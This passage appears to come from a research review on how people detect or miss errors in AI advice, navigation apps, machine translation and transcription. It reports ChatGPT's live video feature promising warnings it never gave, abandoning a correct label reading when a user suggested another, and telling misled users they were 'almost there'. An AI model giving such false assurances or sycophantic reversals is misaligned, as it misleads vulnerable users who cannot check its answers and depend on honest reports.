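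The researchers used other AI models to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. More than 60% of people reported following advice even when these stakes were high. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes, but the evidence for this is limited. They estimated that people followed advice slightly less often when the stakes were higher, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a modest decline. Careful users might also respond to high stakes by checking advice more, for example with a doctor, and following it only if it holds up. The researchers counted these users as following the advice, just like people who acted on it straight away.

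Little of this advice was bad enough to test overreliance. A filter replaced messages it judged harmful before participants saw them. The researchers later found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages had been potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. Following the advice did no obvious harm, but discussing a personal problem brought no lasting improvement in wellbeing compared with talking about hobbies.

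### Court filings and political information

Lawyers who cite cases invented by AI are among the clearest real examples of overreliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had done this. Such cases show that professionals sometimes skip an easy check even when their reputation depends on it. But like the reports in the AI Incident Database, they can't show how common this is, because nobody counts the lawyers who checked their citations and removed the false ones.

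The evidence on political information is more reassuring. The AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to look for information relevant to their vote. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found that using conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet themselves (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). The trials covered political issues such as immigration, so they don't show whether voters can rely on a chatbot for practical details such as the deadline for a postal vote.

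### Do people question answers in everyday use?

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the questions and participants had no personal interest in the answers. Biswas and Lin instead studied real conversations from two collections that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. They looked at 368,644 cases in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user then replied. Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of these cases, either by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it.

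This is far from blind acceptance, but it doesn't show how well users catch errors, because Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right. Yazan and colleagues recorded which answers people checked and found that they checked right answers as often as wrong ones. If people question answers in the same way, more questioning would mean more work without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is also a weak check, since the second answer comes from the same source as the first.

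The figure could understate or overstate how much people scrutinize answers. It counts people as accepting an answer if they carried on without comment, even if they had checked it elsewhere. It also leaves out everyone who read an answer and ended the conversation, and people who share their conversations may not be typical. A language model classified the replies, and one person checked samples of those it labelled as questioning.

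Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) or information (12%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%). Part of the difference may be that people who ask for technical help can often test the answer.

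Users often have little to check an answer against, because answers that mention "research" usually don't link to a study. In the same data, about 32% of answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because the method for detecting such appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time and the records may have lost some links.

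### What makes people defer more or less?

Giving people feedback and a reason to be accurate has the best evidence for reducing deference to wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Their sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, was roughly 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others, though these rates include cases where people would have given the chatbot's answer anyway.

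Wrong advice still did harm despite the improvement. People given incentives and feedback got 46% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% on a puzzle they had to solve without it. For people given neither, the figures were 31% and 42%. Motivated people reasoned better in general, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy by at least as much. Because incentives and feedback came together, we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Users of real chatbots rarely get either in this form, and they may learn that an answer was wrong only much later, if at all.

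Money alone also helped in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. In the experiment with payment reminders, people who could win or lose 10 cents asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people without payment. When the advice appeared automatically, payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so some people must have ignored advice they would otherwise have taken. Larger stakes might have a stronger effect, but the cases of invented citations suggest that they don't always make people check.

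Time pressure did not clearly make people defer more to the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's second experiment. People with 30 seconds per puzzle consulted it slightly less often than people without a limit (50% against 54%) and followed its wrong advice about equally often (72% against 75%). The time limit made people worse at the puzzles whether or not they had help. Thirty seconds may have been too short for some people to use the chatbot at all, so an hour's deadline on a two-hour task might have a different effect.

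People who trust AI more are more likely to follow it when it is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times higher for someone whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average than for someone with average trust. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less in that experiment, but in the second experiment, intelligence did not predict how often people followed advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow personal advice. Since that advice was mostly sound, this doesn't show that they were less careful.

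Expertise partly protects people from following wrong AI advice, as Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists show. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. Such deference is sensible if the AI is usually the better judge, but it means people accept the most errors where they are least able to find them. Cues about which answers to doubt may help doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, such cues, together with a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy, raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

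Knowing that advice comes from an AI can make people warier. *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions*, an early pilot study from Utrecht University, found that people trusted the same written cybersecurity advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human adviser. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, participants knew they were talking to an AI and had been told to treat its advice with caution, but three-quarters still reported following it. Advice may be harder to dismiss after a 20-minute conversation about one's own problem, particularly if the chatbot already has some personal information. When GPT-4o had access to participants' personal details, 78% reported following its advice, compared with 74% when it did not.

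## How do users cope with errors in AI navigation?

Travellers usually learn within minutes whether their directions were right, because they see where the directions lead, whereas someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may never find out whether it was good. But travellers' safety depends on noticing an error before they act on it, which depends on what they can see, hear or touch and how much attention they pay to it.

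### Accidents with navigation devices

*Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) examined 158 incidents involving navigation devices, in which 52 people died. The researchers asked police forces and road-safety agencies in the United States and Germany about such accidents but found no official database, so they built one from English-language news stories published since 2010, leaving out opinion columns and duplicates. Two researchers with degrees in geography and computer science then classified what had happened and how the technology had contributed.

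Crashes made up 57% of the incidents. In another 20% a vehicle got stuck, often somewhere remote, and in 16% people made a long detour, including skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps who arrived in Plagne, 715 km away. Of the 90 crashes, 51 (57%) involved a single vehicle, compared with 15% in a representative sample of American police reports. Many of these drivers hit a low bridge, or a wall or guardrail on a narrow road.

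Where the researchers could identify a technical cause, it was usually (53%) missing or wrong information about a road, such as its width, its surface or the clearance under a bridge. Missing or wrong map features, such as the roads themselves, accounted for only 4%. Errors in road information are hard to spot on the screen, where a farm track and a main road can both appear as a line to follow.

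### Why drivers ignore what they can see

News reports seldom explain what drivers were thinking, so readers have to infer their reasons from a few quotations and the circumstances. Some drivers had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. One set out for a nearby railway station in Belgium and ended up in Croatia after passing road signs in several languages. Another, who drove into a swamp, said she had assumed the road was fine because she didn't know the area. A British family spent four days stuck on a muddy track in Australia after their device suggested what they thought was a big shortcut.

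The shortcut shows why a strange route doesn't always alarm people. The device may be wrong, or it may have information the driver lacks, and a good device often does find a quicker route. Drivers who turned back at every surprise would lose much of the benefit. Drivers go wrong when they keep trusting the shortcut after the asphalt has ended and the rain has started.

Other drivers had few clues that the guidance was wrong. One man, driving at night, reached a motorway ramp beside a railway. His device told him to turn right, and he turned onto the tracks. Ten kilometres later, a train destroyed his car after he had jumped out. Lin and colleagues suspect that the software made such errors worse. It compensates for imprecise satellite signals by moving the displayed position to the nearest road, so a driver on the tracks may see the car shown on the road.

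Distraction was associated with more serious incidents and played a part in 21 of the fatal ones. Some of these were not cases of overreliance, since a driver who kills a cyclist while zooming in on the map has not followed a wrong instruction.

The driver was not local in 78% of the incidents where the reports gave enough information to tell. People use navigation more when they are away from home, so this doesn't prove that visitors are more credulous. But unlike visitors, locals can compare the route with their own memory.

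Like the AI Incident Database, the collection can't show how common the problem is. Newspapers prefer to report dramatic and deadly accidents, and almost all the articles (97%) came from five English-speaking countries.

Newer cases look similar. The Swiss National Science Foundation's article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes a hiking trail in Herisau where cars and delivery trucks keep getting stuck on steep gravel. The trail is closed to vehicles, but according to the article, drivers follow their devices instead of the signs. When Zurich closed many roads for the 2024 cycling world championships, the police partly blamed the traffic chaos on wrong suggestions from Google Maps.

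The Swiss researchers, who analysed 90 news reports of traffic problems caused by navigation systems, suggest telling drivers more about each route and letting them choose. The information matters more than the choice. Lin and colleagues describe a Canadian couple who chose their device's "shortest" route through Nevada without knowing that it included a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

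### What blind travellers can check

A blind pedestrian can't read the sign in Herisau, but she can feel the gravel. She may also have a white cane, her hearing, her memory of the area and somebody to ask. These sources of information cover a shorter distance than sight and reveal fewer kinds of error. With a cane, she can detect a kerb one step ahead but not a branch at head height.

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied how 11 blind people used Be My AI, an app that describes photos and answers questions about them. Participants used it in a laboratory session, then for ten days in their own lives. They generally trusted it less for finding things and judging distances than for other tasks. One participant would use it alone by day but not at night. Another would not use it in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings.

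When participants did ask where something was, some checked the answer by walking up to the object and touching it. One found an exit door with her cane and described the process as trial and error, in which she had to work out whether she or the app had made the mistake. Participants checked text less often, and a few accepted wrong answers about microwave and washing machine controls, which were hard to verify. Their caution about locations seems sensible, especially since the app's terms of service say it is not a mobility aid. But the evidence for this caution comes from interviews with 11 people, and the researchers didn't measure how often participants followed wrong directions.

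*NaviNote* (Chen, Aleotti and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specialised system with 18 blind and low-vision people in a London square. The NaviNote system locates the user, usually to within a metre, by comparing the phone's camera image with an earlier scan of the area. It gives spoken directions, warns of hazards and answers questions. Of the 16 people who completed the navigation task, 14 reached their destination with NaviNote and six did with an app that describes photos.

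Participants asked NaviNote 605 questions and got 34 wrong answers. One participant believed a made-up answer about whom a statue depicted. One in 605 is a poor measure of how well participants caught errors, because most of the answers were right. The researchers attribute only one of the 34 errors to hallucination. If that was the statue answer, as seems likely, the participant believed the only fabrication in the study. Many of the other errors came from failures to find information or carry out a request, and the researchers don't report how many of them participants noticed.

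A statue is a hard case because a blind visitor can't easily tell who it depicts by other means. Another participant was unsure about the statue and recognised that she couldn't check it herself, so she left a recorded note at the spot asking other users to find out.

Errors in position were more worrying. NaviNote sometimes lost track of where the phone was, and one participant stopped about two metres short of the destination. The researchers had told participants to walk as they normally would and use the directions only as a supplement, but participants still trusted the system a great deal. These errors did no harm in a flat, fenced square with researchers following, but an error of two metres could be dangerous at the edge of a railway platform.

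### What people with low vision can check

People with low vision can use their sight to check an app's output, within limits. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NavSight in the Wild*, gave 12 of them a phone app that outlines pavements, kerbs, cars and other objects on the live camera image. The participants used it outdoors for at least five days each and filled in daily surveys. All 12 noticed errors by comparing the outlines with what they saw. One also used common sense, doubting a pavement that appeared as scattered pieces instead of a continuous strip.

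This shows that everyone caught some errors, but they may have missed most of them. If the app and the user both miss a step, the user has no disagreement to notice. This is most likely in conditions that are difficult for both. One woman relied on the app in the rain because the wet kerb looked too much like the pavement for her to tell them apart. But she and two others found that rain also made the app worse at recognising where to walk, and it sometimes mistook puddles for pavement.

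Participants judged errors by their consequences. Five found false alarms occasionally helpful, since a mislabelled object might still be a tripping hazard. In a shopping centre, the app mistook the aisles for pavements, which helped one woman find her way between the shelves. Participants worried much more about errors that hid a danger, such as when the app coloured a step as part of the pavement.

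Their tolerance for false alarms had limits. Two participants trusted the app less because its errors seemed random. For example, it marked a drink bottle as a pole but missed a nearby bench. Others found explanations for the errors and changed how they used the app. Two believed that it made fewer mistakes when it had fewer objects to look for, so they turned off detection for some objects. The study doesn't show whether they were right, but the change also meant that the app would no longer warn them about those objects.

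Looking at the app could itself be a hazard, as it was for some of the drivers. One participant said she wasn't watching her feet while she looked at the phone. An 88-year-old man avoided this by never using the app while walking. On one outing he stopped, checked the screen and put the phone away 28 times in 36 minutes. No participant reported a fall or injury, but with 12 people using the app for about a week, even a fairly serious risk could have gone unnoticed.

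### Asking a chatbot for directions

A chatbot with access to the phone's camera seems well suited to help with these problems because users can ask it about anything, but in one study its directions were mostly wrong or unclear. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) accompanied eight blind and low-vision people as they used ChatGPT's live video feature to find things such as an umbrella, a lift and a sheltered bench. It was good at answering questions about objects clearly in view, but it told one woman about a staircase behind her that didn't exist.

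She could discover that error by turning round, but silence was harder to interpret. Several participants asked ChatGPT to tell them when it saw an obstacle, a sign or the umbrella. It agreed, but it only spoke when someone asked a question, and one participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times. A user who has asked for warnings will naturally take silence to mean that the way is clear, which is an error of omission. Another participant tested the promise by moving the camera around the room, and when he heard nothing, he concluded that ChatGPT was lying.

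Asking again was not a reliable check either. ChatGPT correctly told a blind woman that two spray bottles had a grapefruit scent, but when she asked whether it was actually peppermint, it changed its answer and claimed that the label said peppermint. She noticed that it similarly seemed to assume there were signs when she asked about them. It also told her that the lift should be behind a door, and when she asked about this, it said it had guessed from typical building layouts.

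ChatGPT sometimes asked blind users to check its guidance by reading a label or looking for a sign, which required sight. It also told people they were "almost there" when it had misled them. A warning not to use the feature for live navigation appeared only briefly on the screen, and screen readers could not access it.

These observations come from eight people and a feature released in December 2024. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the study is better evidence about which errors to test for than about how common they are today. The study also includes a good example of advice the user could check. When a woman with some sight in one eye couldn't see a glass door, ChatGPT told her to walk towards the bright area. She could see the light, and she listened for people coming in.

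Users' impressions are a poor guide to how accurate AI navigation assistants are. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of an AI agent that answers blind people's questions about street-view images. Users rated its answers as accurate, but also said it was hard to tell whether an answer was right.

### Unused evidence and missing evidence

The driver in Herisau and the blind visitor at the statue both accept a wrong answer, but they need different help. The driver has a sign in front of him and doesn't act on it. A product can help him by drawing his attention to the road. For example, when its position signal is doubtful, the device can ask him to confirm that he is not on a track. Reminding him to watch the road every time the device starts helps much less, and Lin and colleagues say such blanket warnings are known to be ineffective.

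The visitor could pay perfect attention and still not know whom the statue depicts. She needs another source of information, or a warning that the system's answer is uncertain. Under the checking rule, the driver will probably catch the error if he looks, while the visitor has almost no chance of catching hers, however closely she looks.

Whether users can see doesn't fully determine which of these two groups they fall into. The man on the railway tracks could see but had little useful evidence in the dark. Some NaviNote users had canes and other skills but still heavily trusted directions that had drifted. A product therefore has to deal with both problems, and which one matters more can change with the light and weather.

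Liu and colleagues built TouchingSpace, which supplies some of the missing evidence by turning a laptop trackpad into a map that a blind person can explore with a finger before a trip. The trackpad vibrates when the finger enters a building or other place, and a conversational agent answers questions. If the agent says the theatre is north-east of the station, the user can move her finger north-east from the station to check. The 14 participants checked spoken directions this way.

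By touching the map, users can catch mistakes the agent makes in reading it, but not mistakes in the map itself, because the agent and the touchable map use the same geographic data. Wrong or missing map data was the most common technical cause of the accidents that Lin and colleagues collected. To catch these errors, users need a source that doesn't depend on the map, such as a cane or a person who knows the street.

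### What an error-tolerance requirement should name

A single accuracy figure is little help in judging whether a navigation system is safe enough. NaviNote answered 83% of questions correctly, but in that figure a wrong answer about a statue counts the same as a wrong answer about a step. A useful requirement would specify the type of error, the place, the time the user has to recover and a second way to check. The times below are rough estimates.

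| Error | Place | Time to recover | Second way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong town with a similar name | Motorway | Hours | Road signs |
| Low bridge missing from the map | Road, tall lorry | Seconds | Height sign |
| Dirt track treated as a normal road | Remote area in heavy rain | Minutes, until the car gets stuck | Road surface, weather |
| Position wrong by two metres | Fenced square, blind user | Minutes | Cane, touch, passers-by |
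| Position wrong by two metres | Platform edge, blind user | A second or two | Cane |
| Step shown as flat pavement | Street, user with low vision | A second or two | Remaining sight in good light, cane |
| No warning of a branch at head height | Street, blind user | A second or two | Often none |

The two rows about position describe the same technical fault, but a requirement could reasonably allow that fault far more often in the square than on the platform. The requirement should also set separate limits for false alarms and missed dangers. NavSight's users put up with some false alarms, but people would learn to ignore real alarms if too many were false, as industrial operators do with oversensitive alarms.

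The time users have to recover from an error is easy to overestimate. NaviNote took 10.8 seconds on average to answer a question, and someone walking at 1.2 metres a second covers about 13 metres in that time. Asking a question is therefore too slow for checking whether there is a kerb just ahead. NaviNote plays safety warnings automatically, but only within 1.5 metres of the hazard. At the same walking speed, the user has little more than a second to hear the warning, understand it and stop. People who walk slowly with a cane have longer, so the requirement should state which users it assumes.

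A second way to check the AI's guidance helps only if the user can use it in that place. A cane can detect a step but not an overhanging branch, and on an empty street at night there is no passer-by to ask. Where the user has no way to check, the system has to be reliable enough on its own or decline to give directions.

The studies of blind and low-vision users can help decide which errors to name, but they are too small to set permitted error rates. They had 8 to 18 participants each, relied heavily on self-reported trust, and mostly took place where a mistake would do little harm. Setting rates would require tests that measure how often users follow particular wrong instructions and how quickly they recover.

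The rates should also account for what people would use instead. Only six of 16 participants reached their destination with the photo app, and one NaviNote user said she didn't always want to wait for a sighted person before going out. If the limit were so strict that no product could meet it, she would have to use the photo app, wait for someone or stay at home.

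## How do users cope with errors when AI translates, transcribes or describes?

People use AI to translate, transcribe or describe something because they can't do it themselves or don't have the time. This makes errors harder to notice than in navigation, where a traveller eventually sees the wrong street. A doctor may be unable to read the instructions an AI has translated into Chinese for a patient, and a blind person can't look at a label to check what an app read out. Errors are also hard to notice because AI output can be fluent even when it is wrong.

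An error may harm someone other than the person who chose to use the system. If the Chinese instructions contain a wrong dose, the patient takes it. Checking takes the doctor's time but protects the patient, so a doctor who considered only her own interests would check too little.

### Deciding whether to share a translation

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested how well physicians decide whether to give a patient a machine translation. The 65 physicians, none of whom knew Chinese, saw 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions with Google Translate's Chinese versions. They decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, then went through the same sentences again with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality estimate, which was another model's assessment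 of how much of the meaning the translation had kept. The other 35 saw a back-translation, which was Google Translate's translation of the Chinese back into English.

Quality estimates improved the physicians' decisions overall. On a score that rewards confident right decisions and penalises confident wrong ones, physicians with quality estimates improved from 11.2 to 19.6, while those with back-translations barely changed (7.9 to 8.6). But back-translations were much better at exposing dangerous errors. For example, 94% of physicians with a back-translation rejected a faulty translation of instructions for taking two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those with a quality estimate. For a faulty translation of a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

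The quality estimates were often wrong about the riskiest translations. Bilingual physicians had judged that nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. The model labelled two of these as consistent with the original and five as keeping most of its meaning.

Back-translation may also have made physicians more reluctant to share anything, since those who saw it were worse than the other group at recognising good translations. That reluctance would do more harm in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers chose error-prone sentences and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. In earlier research that Mehandru and colleagues cite, only 8% of Google's Chinese sentences and 2% of its Spanish ones risked clinically significant harm. Overly suspicious physicians would mostly withhold good translations, and patients would go home without written instructions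 they could read. A back-translation can also mislead, because the second translation may add an error or hide one in the Chinese.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) found that back-translation also helps people without medical training. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether 20 translations of Covid-19 guidance were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Participants made the right decision 72% of the time with a back-translation, and 77% with a table comparing answers to factual questions based on the original with answers based on the back-translation. Highlighting suspected errors did not significantly help, probably because the highlights were on Spanish words that participants couldn't read. Participants rated an AI's written assessment just as helpful as a back-translation, but it more often led them to change a right decision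 to a wrong one (13% of cases against 7%).

Readers who need a translation have even less to go on, because they can't read the original. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a museum experiment in which 452 visitors used English translations of Spanish messages to work out where a fictional visitor had been. One message said that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which described a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a wall of sticky notes. Visitors with good Spanish noticed errors like this. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes in meaning, and those with none did not reliably notice either.

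Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and they were divided among three kinds of error, so the experiment could have missed some ability among them to spot errors. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translations because they didn't know how to assess them, rather than because they felt sure of them. Consistent with this, people who knew less Spanish were less confident. A warning that translations can be wrong would therefore help these visitors little, because they would still have no way to check.

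### Average quality and reversed meanings

Live speech leaves even less time for checking. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app's translations into six languages with those of medical interpreters, using 14 passages of doctors' speech from real consultations, averaging 79 words. A clinician judged 33% of the app's translations clinically wrong, compared with 5% of the interpreters'. The app's error rate was 14% for Spanish and Vietnamese and 43% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. In one case, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning", which could lead a patient to skip a daily medicine.

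The study is small, and the interpreters' results also varied. The Amharic interpreter made clinically significant errors in three of the 14 passages. The app's error rate per passage also depends on how long the passages are. If 8% of sentences contain a serious error and the errors are independent, about 34% of five-sentence passages contain at least one.

A test of another app was more favourable. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) had nine bilingual clinicians rate an English–Spanish medical app and certified interpreters on scripted consultations. The app scored 4.70 out of 5 for conveying the meaning, and the interpreters scored 4.82.

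An average like this can conceal very different errors. The app would score 4.70 if 30% of its sentences each lost one point for a clumsy word, or if 7.5% got the lowest mark for reversing the meaning, with the rest perfect in either case. A hospital that saw only the average could not tell which kind of error the app was making. Singh and colleagues found that most of the app's remaining errors concerned delivery, such as misplaced pauses, so it was probably closer to the first case.

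Hospitals also need to know the rate of serious errors for each language. *Beyond translation* describes a 2025 evaluation in which GPT-4 and Google Translate accurately translated over 90% of sentences in medical instructions into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the figures were about 89% and 80%, and up to 6% of the sets of instructions contained potentially harmful errors. Good results in Spanish are therefore weak evidence that a Russian-speaking patient will get safe instructions.

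### Invented passages in transcripts

Speech-recognition software can write whole sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this in OpenAI's model Whisper. They ran 13,140 short interview clips through it twice in spring 2023 and looked for extra text that differed between the two transcripts. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper had invented text at least once in 187 clips (1.4%), which works out to about four invented passages per hour of audio.

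Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the inventions as harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority, such as by sending the reader to a website. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and people being killed. Many other inventions were harmless, such as a phrase repeated several times.

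Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from people without it. Long pauses seem to contribute to the difference, because Whisper may treat the background noise during them as speech. The gap is modest, but it means people who have trouble expressing themselves are more likely to have false words attributed to them.

When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 of Whisper's transcripts still contained invented text. Two-thirds of the clips had produced invented text in both earlier runs, so the drop is too large to be chance. The researchers found no comparable inventions when they ran the same clips through systems from five other companies. But they had selected these clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often the other systems fail on other recordings.

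Later tests found the same problem in other speech models and in a newer version of Whisper. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other models produced text for 25% to 36% of recordings that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the researchers' own method. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a newer version of Whisper produced text for 40% of recordings without speech in one test. The figure was 87% in another test, described in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), and the researchers reduced it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals.

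These rates depend heavily on which sounds researchers choose, and they can't be applied to ordinary conversation. But they do show a gap in the standard accuracy measure, the word error rate, which compares a transcript with the words spoken. A model can have an excellent word error rate and still write sentences during silence, because silence has no words to compare them with.

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a medical note. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 approved scribes on two simulated consultations (Ars Technica, *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, 2026). All 20 had at least one problem, and 45% fabricated something (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). If the scribes were equally prone to fabrication, about one note in four contained a fabrication. A consultant objected that the test is out of date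 and newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). That may well be true, but the objection doesn't show how much better they are.

### Two serious errors a week

Suppose a clinic holds 200 consultations a week and its AI system makes a serious error in 1% of them. The clinic would average two serious errors a week, or about 100 a year. A doctor with 20 consultations a week would encounter one about every five weeks. Who could detect an error depends on what the clinic uses the system for.

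| | Doctor's instructions, translated for the patient | Note of the visit, drafted from a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The doctor knows what she meant but can't read the translation | The patient knows what he said but may never see the note |
| Reader | The patient may notice nonsense, but not a plausible wrong dose | The doctor can compare the note with her memory; a later reader can only spot contradictions |
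| Institution | It can pay a bilingual reviewer to check a sample | It can compare a sample with the recordings, if it keeps them |

The doctor who held the consultation has the best chance of catching an error in the note, if she reads it while she still remembers the conversation. Ontario did not require doctors to confirm that they had read their notes, according to CP24 (2026). The auditor general, whose voice sounded different than usual, asked her own doctor to look at the transcript. Later, a recording may be the only evidence of what people said. Nabla, which sells a medical transcription tool, erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Say AI Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024). Erasing the audio protects patients' privacy but makes it impossible to check the transcript against the recording.

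The clinic could easily miss the problem too. If it checked ten random notes a week, it would find a faulty one about every ten weeks. Average ratings would hardly help, since two notes with the lowest mark among 198 perfect ones would only lower the average from 5 to 4.96. By the rule Lijo describes, the clinic would have to check about 300 notes in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%.

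Some interpreting errors get past the doctor, the patient and the AI scribe. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), a human interpreter made 20 scripted errors during staged consultations between English-speaking doctors and Spanish-speaking patients. One AI scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes, and another carried 12. In one consultation, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes wrote that the patient had denied having black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding.

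The patient had answered truthfully, and the note matched what the doctor remembered asking and hearing. Only someone who knew both languages and had heard the whole exchange could have found the mistake. But the scribes sometimes corrected the interpreter. One recorded wheezing that the patient had mentioned in Spanish and the interpreter had left out.

Doctors already watch body language to try to judge whether a patient has understood, according to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025). But a patient who receives a clear but wrong instruction has no reason to look confused. Feinberg and colleagues recommend methods such as teach-back, in which patients explain the instructions in their own words. This could expose the error about the daily medicine if the system translates the patient's explanation correctly. It would not expose the error about black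 stools, because the patient never heard that part of the question.

### Descriptions for blind users

A blind person who asks an app to read a label is also the person most likely to suffer if the app gets it wrong. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six blind and low-vision people in the United States and found that they often blamed themselves for an app's errors. One said "garbage in, garbage out", explaining that the app couldn't identify an object if the lighting or distance was wrong.

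A user who blames her photo for an error may often be right, since poor photos make errors more likely. But she usually can't tell whether the photo or the model caused the error. If she blames her photo every time, she will keep trusting the app however often it errs. An app could help by telling her when a photo is too dark or blurred, and by flagging uncertain descriptions when the photo is good. Six interviews can't show how common self-blame is, but they give developers a reason to test for it.

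The participants also adjusted their checks to the stakes. One participant didn't care whether the app mistook Coke for Pepsi but said she would double-check medicine. She usually took three or four pictures of an object from different angles and believed the app if it gave the same answer three times. This protects against errors caused by glare or a label that is partly out of view, but not against errors the model makes every time, such as confusing two medicines with similar names.

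Another participant scanned a tin's barcode first and then checked whether the app's description agreed. This is a stronger check because the barcode doesn't depend on how the model interprets the picture. With medicine, though, a barcode may confirm the product but not the dose a pharmacist has printed for a particular patient. A third participant liked to ask things like "Are you sure that's a red shirt?", and the app might then correct itself to maroon. But asking again is unreliable, as in the case of the grapefruit-scented spray.

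When an app behaved oddly with a document or money, one participant gave up on it and called a human volunteer. This works only if the error seems odd, so it fails when a wrong amount is plausible. The 19 blind and low-vision people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) preferred to ask a person about medical, financial and other high-stakes matters in the first place, which is safer because they didn't have to notice an error before getting help. They found it easiest to catch errors on subjects they already knew about, where they needed the app least.

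Dey and colleagues point out that this habit requires users to know in advance which questions are high-stakes. For example, someone might ask an app what kind of soup is in a tin and consider the question trivial, even though the soup contains something she is allergic to.

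## Which designs help users accept good advice and reject bad advice?

Someone who considers a question trivial won't check the answer, so designers have tried to build checks and reminders into the product, using explanations, links, warnings, delays and buttons. Any of these can change how often people accept right advice as well as wrong advice. A trial that reports only the effect on wrong advice can make a harmful design look good.

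### Why lowering trust is not enough

The birdwatcher's app was right in 70 of their 100 disagreements. If a stern warning made her follow it in a random 50 of them instead of 80, she would accept 15 wrong answers instead of 24. But she would also reject 35 right answers instead of 14, so her total of correct identifications would drop from 62 to 50.

How good or bad the exchange is depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a share p of the advice is right, and a design lowers acceptance of wrong advice by w percentage points and acceptance of right advice by r. If either the user or the AI is right in each case, but not both, and the two errors are equally costly, the design improves decisions only when

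(1 − p) × w > p × r.

When half the advice is right, w only has to be larger than r, but when 90% is right, w has to be more than nine times r. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the left side is multiplied by five, and a cruder design can be worth having.

The trials of chatbot answers described below all used advice that was wrong at least half the time. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but it makes designs that leave people more suspicious of all advice look better than they would if the advice were more accurate.

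### Explanations and the cost of checking them

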